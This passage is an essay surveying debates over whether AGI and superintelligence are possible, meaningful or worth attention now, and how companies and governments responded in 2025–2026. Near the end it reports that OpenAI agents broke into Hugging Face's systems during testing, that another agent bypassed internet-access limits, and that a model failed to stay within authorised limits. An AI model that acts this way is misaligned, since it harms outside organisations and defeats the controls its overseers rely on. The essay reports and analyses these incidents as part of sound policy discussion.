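They concede that the well-known flaws in AI benchmarks don't prove their case, but they predict that tests which developers keep renewing and hold back from training will show that machines can't cope with material absent from their training data. The evidence so far is mostly against this prediction. Astra, for example, worked out most of the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people needed.

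An older argument for impossibility starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem. Any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable, and one such statement means, in effect, "these rules cannot prove this statement". The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, and that the human mind therefore can't be a machine following those rules. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in 1989.

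The usual reply is that the mathematician can see that the statement is true only if she knows the rules are consistent. She has no way of knowing that about rules as complicated as whatever her own brain follows, and people do contradict themselves. Machines are in a similar position. The proof that Breitner's checker never accepts a false theorem, for example, assumes that standard set theory is sound. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, a machine could miss a few statements of this unusual kind and still be far better than people at nearly everything else.

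### The theorem about learning to be human

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that a computer could have human-like intelligence in principle. They claim to prove that nobody can produce one in practice by learning from data, because the amount of work would be astronomical.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n². Problems whose time grows like 2ⁿ are intractable. If n is 100, n² is 10,000 steps, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

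The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with much better working conditions than any real one. She can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation and what a human did in it, with no errors in the data. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and only has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n).

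Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) is the set of those a human might show in s. The fraction |B(s)|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like, the chance is 1%. The program only has to beat chance by the margin ε(n), which can be tiny and may shrink as situations get more complicated, though not exponentially fast. Dr. Ingenia needs to find such a program only some of the time.

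According to van Rooij and colleagues, even this is intractable. They prove it by contradiction, using an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone receives examples that each pair a string of n bits with a single bit. They are promised that either a short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and they must say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions.

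Suppose Dr. Ingenia did have a fast method. Someone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each bit as a behaviour, and test the program it returned on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. If many attempts all failed, there would almost certainly be none. That would solve an intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously.

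*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof gives it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Those can follow almost any pattern a computer could generate, including patterns designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a code-scrambling function. A method could fail on those patterns and still work well on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For instance, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey grammar.

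The proof would be valid if the task were to learn from any examples at all. But then the theorem would show only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, and would not be specific to people.

Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof depends on the examples being human behaviour. One could replace "AGI" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs, and prove that this is intractable too, yet neural networks have done it since 2012. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

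Van Rooij and colleagues could respond that human behaviour does include the unlearnable patterns, since they regard human thought as open-ended and note that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, and points out that learning may become easy if the data includes what they write down along the way. Some human behaviour is unlearnable. For example, if a spy encrypts messages with a secret key that is used only once, no machine can learn to predict what she will write next. But no other person could predict it either, so this wouldn't make the machine less intelligent than a person.

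The success of language models also suggests that the theorem doesn't describe actual human behaviour. At each step, a model chooses among about 100,000 possible tokens and often predicts exactly the one a person wrote, which is far better than chance. This doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, which concerns how fast the work grows as situations get more complicated. Success at any particular size is compatible with it, but for the same reason the theorem couldn't rule out any particular machine.

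Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is learnable, and thinks somebody could conceivably repair the proof. They would need to define "human-like" exactly and account for the fact that a method suited to a particular kind of data can succeed where a blind search would fail, as networks designed for images do with photographs.

Even a repaired theorem would mostly not apply to superintelligence, because the theorem concerns machines that behave like people. A superintelligence has to do better than people, and it will behave less like them the further it surpasses them. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess without any human games and plays moves that no human would.

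### Whether the idea means anything

Smolinski also complained that six computer scientists would give twelve definitions of superintelligence. If the term has no settled meaning, the claim that superintelligence is coming is neither true nor false, and predicting when it will arrive makes no sense.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this complaint into mathematics, though for AGI. He writes AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), meaning that the system A is generally intelligent relative to four things:

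- T, the set of tasks;
- μ, how often each task comes up;
- Π, the way of scoring performance; and
- B, the budget of computing power, time, data and tools.

He then sets nine conditions. The simplest, breadth, requires the system to reach a certain score on all but a small fraction δ of the tasks it meets. Others cover learning, transfer, robustness, tool use and accurately estimating its chance of success. Majumdar shows that the same system can satisfy the conditions for one mixture of tasks and fail them for another. He concludes that "A is AGI" has no meaning until somebody specifies all four things, and that forecasts made without specifying them are "category errors".

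This is a fair criticism of Benaich's two-word prediction "AGI 2027". It doesn't affect the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which specified the tasks, the pass mark and the maximum cost. Generality can also be relative and still meaningful, as speed is. A passenger walking down a train moves at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and perhaps 200 km/h relative to the track. Majumdar also says that humans don't satisfy any formal notion of generality either. If his argument made AGI incoherent, it would also make the ordinary belief that people are more versatile than chess programs incoherent.

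He overstates two of his results. One is his claim that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mixture of tasks can stop a system from being AGI. His proof shifts weight onto a task that the system fails, but the shift has to be larger than δ, the allowed failure rate. If that rate is 5%, the proof has to move more than 5% of the weight. A smaller shift matters only if the system was already close to failing, as with any exam that has a pass mark.

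Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI, and therefore that an AI can't certify its own successors. He relies on Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program does. The theorem applies equally to whether a program adds numbers correctly, yet people can test or verify a particular spreadsheet well enough to rely on it. It also isn't clear that the theorem applies to Majumdar's systems, because it covers programs that may run forever and his have to stay within a budget. A company improving its AI would need only good evidence that the new version was better.

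A related objection is that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so nothing can have vastly more of it. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless for this reason. There are good grounds for his premise, as discussed in an earlier section, since any total score depends on how the separate abilities are weighted.

But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine that beats the best people at every task in a set has the higher average however anyone weights the tasks. Bostrom's definition comes close to this, since it requires a machine to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains. The choice of weights therefore matters much less for superintelligence than for AGI, where a system may be ahead at some things and behind at others. "Greatly" and "virtually all" are vague, so some cases would be borderline,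 but others would be clear.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also think the idea of a scale of intelligence is confused. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they instead distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (its ability to change the world around it). People today are far more powerful than their ancestors of 20,000 years ago, with much the same brains, because they have better tools and institutions. In their view, the important question about an advanced AI is how much power people give it, which people can limit. They also see AI as one of the tools that make people more capable.

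Narayanan and Kapoor address the worry that a sufficiently capable system could gain power that nobody meant to give it, for example by persuading people or by foreseeing events that they can't. They argue that chess, where machines far outperform people, is unusual. In many fields, they say, outcomes depend partly on chance, and skilled people already do about as well as anyone could. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the forecasters work in teams with simple automated tools.

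Recent evidence on persuasion weakens the sceptics' case. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. So trained people are not close to the limit of persuasion in general.

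Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still stands, because they limited it to persuading people to act against their own interests and had already pointed out that people often give to charity voluntarily. Persuading someone to hand over a password that would ruin her employer is much harder. But the limit makes the prediction less reassuring. A voter loses almost nothing by changing her mind, so a system that was superhuman only at persuading people who have little to lose could still affect an election.

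Language models have done better at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test scores forecasts by the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101, after adjustment for question difficulty. The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from the end of 2025 to the start of 2028.

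If AI only matched skilled people, that wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who say only that AI won't meaningfully outperform them. But there is reason to doubt that skilled people have reached the limit of accuracy, at least in forecasting technology. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress several times, as the section on forecasts showed. One miss could be bad luck, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that more accurate forecasts were possible.

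If both predictions hold, a machine could still be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which allows for a few fields in which it isn't far ahead of people, but it would be less able to gain power by foresight or talk. The argument is most likely to weaken with time where it relies on the help that people get from tools. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a strong player working with a chess program could beat the program alone. The programs kept improving, and today the human partner adds almost nothing.

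## Whether superintelligence deserves attention now

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told a conference that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. His point was that superintelligence was too far off for anyone to do useful work on it, not that it was impossible. That was a reasonable view at the time. The best neural networks of 2015 labelled photographs and transcribed speech, and they had very little in common with a machine that could escape human control.

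Ng's comparison assumes that people would have plenty of warning, though. Mars can't become overpopulated by surprise, because people would have to land there and have children for generations. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell instead compared the situation to the whole human race planning to move to Mars without considering what it will breathe there. Ng and Russell disagreed mainly about whether anyone was already working toward superintelligence. DeepMind had been trying to build general intelligence since 2010, and OpenAI began trying nine months after Ng spoke.

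The Obama White House took a position close to Ng's in October 2016. Its report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should respond in almost the same way whether or not the concerns were justified, by dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused and funding research on longer-term ones. This was sensible advice about the modest policies under discussion in 2016, but it doesn't apply to a ban on superintelligence, which makes sense only if the concerns are at least partly justified.

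### The charge of distraction

In 2023 critics began to argue that concern about superintelligence was harmful as well as premature. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and in May leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* responded in June with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2024), quotes the editorial's claim that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

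*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives the example of voluntary commitments that the White House had just negotiated with the leading AI companies. These covered only models more powerful than any then available, so the companies promised little about the reliability or economic effects of the products they were already selling. Sam Altman had likewise proposed to Congress a licensing scheme that would not apply to models that already existed.

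In the December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan described the people he thinks are overlooked because of talk about superintelligence. They include Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices dictate their movements, and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who spend their days looking at violence and child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter it.

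The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, is more worried about the promises made for AGI than the warnings about it. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" and cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who played down the climate impact of data centres by saying that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further, tracing the pursuit of AGI to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that advocates of AGI use the language of safety to avoid being held accountable. Gebru's institute, DAIR, summarises their paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

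These critics make two claims that people often treat as one. One, which researchers can test, is that attention to superintelligence takes attention away from present harms. The other is that talk of superintelligence serves the interests of the people building AI. Even if the second claim is entirely true, it is not evidence about whether superintelligence is coming.

### Testing whether attention moves

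The best test so far comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

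The doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale of 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines distracted people from those harms. The second of these rises could easily be chance once Hoes and Gilardi allow for the number of hypotheses they tested. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

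One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The larger third experiment found a change of +0.11, indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction.

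But these are ratings, and a person can rate every danger as a 10, while foundations have limited money and parliaments have limited time for debate. The experiments also measured people's reactions to a handful of headlines, not to years of coverage. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

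The evidence about institutions is mixed. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 held four round tables on risks, three of them on subjects connected with existential risk. Just before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that covered fraud, discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as the most powerful models. O'Sullivan acknowledges this breadth but points out that the order placed its strongest obligations on developers of very large models. Even so, the order shows that a government can consider more than one kind of danger at a time.

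AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. This would show that safety research took money from work on present harms only if the foundation would otherwise have funded that work, and it might have funded another cause, such as mosquito nets. Groups that work on present harms don't seem to have lost money when existential risk became prominent. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work.

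These figures can't settle the question either, because interest in AI as a whole was rising, and funding for present harms might have risen even more without competition from existential risk. A better test would compare similar foundations or legislatures that took up existential risk at different times. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported. On present evidence, that finding seems right for the public but unproven for institutions.

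Campaigners who worry about extinction may even need to talk about the issues the other side raises. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. Concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Whose interests the talk serves

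Companies gain from talk of AGI and superintelligence (see the section on forecasts). That is a good reason to discount what their executives say, but not to believe the opposite. Similarly, firms that remove asbestos profit from people's fear of it, but asbestos does cause cancer.

The sensible response is to look for people who don't gain from raising the alarm. Russell and Yoshua Bengio are academics, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. They could be wrong, but company profits don't explain why they are worried. A company with a model to sell this year also has an obvious reason to call it safe.

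Critics disagree about how talk of future AI would benefit the companies. The *Nature* editorial predicted that it would weaken regulation, whereas O'Shaughnessy worried that it would lead to licences that large companies could afford and small competitors couldn't. What happened in California in 2024 fits neither account well. Fear of future AI led legislators to pass SB 1047, a bill aimed specifically at catastrophic harm from the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

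Gebru and Torres's argument from history has a similar limit. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which still works. An idea's origin can help explain why people pursue it and whom they forget about, which matters when deciding whether anyone should build AGI. But it doesn't show whether anyone will succeed. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan also questions whether the label, an acronym for a loose group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, explains anything about the people it covers.

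AI Now has a better case against Schmidt's climate argument, because even someone who expects superintelligence in five years can reject that prospect as a justification for today's pollution. A data centre certainly produces emissions, but its contribution to a machine that might solve climate change is a guess.

### Near-term and long-term

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh tried to settle this dispute before it became prominent. They argued that people working on present and future problems should work together because the problems are connected. One connection is what they call path dependence, meaning that decisions made now can heavily constrain later choices. For example, if hospitals and courts come to rely on systems that nobody can inspect, it will be much harder to insist on inspection when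 the systems are more powerful.

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to the labels themselves in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They argued that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions about a piece of research:

- whether it concerns today's AI or much more advanced systems;
- whether it concerns immediate effects or effects over decades;
- whether the problem is well understood or speculative; and
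- whether it covers harms of every size or only extreme ones.

A study of how recommendation algorithms might change democracy over fifty years looks at the long-term, speculative effects of today's technology. Either camp could claim the study or leave it to the other. Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted researchers to state their priorities on each question separately, partly to help them notice neglected combinations.

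In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) similarly urged *Time*'s readers to discuss both kinds of harm, and Price thinks regulation would be less effective if it addressed only one. Some work helps with both. A method for finding out why a neural network rejected a job applicant may also help show whether a more capable network is deceiving its owners.

But better labels don't remove every conflict. Paying content moderators properly and controlling a superintelligence through a treaty on very large training runs address different harms, and neither measure reduces both. Someone with a fixed budget still has to choose between them, and the choice depends on how likely and how bad each harm is.

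### The argument for starting early

Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years, and safeguards take 10 years to develop. If work starts now, there is a 25% chance (10/40) that superintelligence will arrive before the safeguards are ready. If work starts in 10 years, the safeguards will not be ready until year 20, and the chance rises to 50% (20/40).

The difference depends on how far ahead the arrival might be:

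| Arrival equally likely within | Late if work starts now | Late if work starts in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 50% | 100% |
| 40 years | 25% | 50% |
| 100 years | 10% | 20% |
| 400 years | 2.5% | 5% |

Ng's Mars comparison fits the bottom row, where ten years of delay add only 2.5 percentage points. The midpoint of the 40-year case is 2046, close to several of the median forecasts for human-level AI described earlier, although superintelligence would presumably come later.

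The work will probably be easier once people know what the machines look like, but in this example that doesn't justify waiting. If waiting ten years cut the work from ten years to four, the safeguards would be ready in year 14 and the chance of being late would still be 35%. Waiting is harmless only if people can count on at least ten years' warning. They probably can't, because researchers have repeatedly misjudged when milestones would arrive, usually expecting them too late. The case for waiting therefore has to be that starting now costs too much or achieves too little.

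Price argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*'s rockets fail. Their managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real risk was nearer one in 100. Price suggests that the limit for a danger to everyone alive should be at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

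One objection to this rule is that it would let anyone demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price answers that nobody is relying on tiny probabilities here, since serious researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe far above one in a million. That meets the objection, but we still can't tell from his rule how much good any particular precaution would do, and the case for attention now depends on that.

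Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is one in 1,000, and a $10 billion programme would reduce that chance by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, the programme would prevent 800,000 expected deaths at $12,500 each. American regulators are often willing to spend around $13 million to prevent one death, about a thousand times as much. But if the programme reduced the chance by only a millionth, it would prevent eight expected deaths, at more than $1 billion each. Nobody knows which estimate is closer for most proposed safeguards. Sceptics who say it is too early to do anything useful are in effect choosing the second, which may be right for some kinds of work but not others.

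### What early preparation can cost

People who prepare for superintelligence before it exists may prepare for the wrong kind of system. Much of the early work on controlling it imagined a system pursuing a single formal goal with perfect logic. Companies then built language models, which learn from human writing and have no such explicit goal. O'Sullivan describes the early work as brilliant but cut off from real AI, and compares it to medieval theology. He grants, however, that it clarified questions about control that people later found useful.

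Some precautions have serious drawbacks even if they work. Licences for training advanced models would burden small firms and developers who publish their models openly. O'Shaughnessy also feared that belief in an imminent superintelligence would push the United States towards more extreme restrictions on China's access to chips, which could make a conflict between the two countries more likely. Price's rule applies to this danger too, because a war between nuclear powers would be catastrophic. Anyone who proposes a precaution that might provoke such a war has to take that risk into account.

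Another drawback is that fewer groups get a say once AI is treated as a matter of national security. Governments then discuss it in places such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups and poorer countries are not represented. O'Shaughnessy expects attention to economic and social harms to fall as a result. This is a more plausible way for attention to be drawn from those harms than the one Hoes and Gilardi tested, because it doesn't require anybody to care less about them.

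Concern about superintelligence can also speed up its development. When OpenAI started in 2015, its founders wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could help or damage society. A decade later, OpenAI was leading the race. AI Now argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to accelerate the industry. Their influence is hard to measure, but OpenAI and Anthropic both began with people who said they were worried.

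Many of these drawbacks apply only to particular measures, not to preparation in general. Outside audits, incident reporting and better protection against the theft of models would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. If, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the danger depends on how much power people give AI, rules about that power would be useful too. The 2016 White House argument still holds for such measures, and people can support them without forming a view about superintelligence, but a government that wants to ban or license training does need such a view.

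### How companies and governments responded

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. They have no obvious commercial interest in common. No government adopted the prohibition.

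The companies acted after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing in July 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic announced that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI halted more of its work after another agent bypassed limits on its internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

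These pauses cost money, so they are better evidence of real concern than a speech. However, they were responses to what existing models had done, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. They also make it harder to separate present harms from future ones. In 2023 an AI acting outside its owners' control was a standard example of a speculative danger, and by the autumn of 2026 Hugging Face's engineers had dealt with one.

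On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to do the same, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". A sceptic could point out that companies already in the lead have the least to lose from an agreed limit on the pace of development. That doesn't make the limit a bad idea, but it is a good reason to let outsiders help set it.

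Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat, though he also said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said more bluntly that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

Trump nevertheless put the word into official use. After President Xi Jinping's visit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. On September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence. The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

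Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that the accord uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because Trump prefers the term. The September order uses it broadly enough to include a spam filter. The American government's use of the term therefore doesn't mean that it now expects a machine that outdoes people at nearly everything. From then on, counting official mentions of superintelligence will badly overstate official concern about it.

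The one-page accord cannot be enforced in court. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. After a later meeting on December 3, the White House said that each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of its models. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. One purpose of the controls is to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face. O'Sullivan could fairly object that it is unclear how these measures would help a warehouse worker.

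Cooperation with China looks less certain. Despite the progress at the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety within days of the accord (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In October, a campaign called Team Human began demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. Such an agreement would need the support of the American and Chinese governments, and Trump has so far also refused to slow AI down unilaterally.
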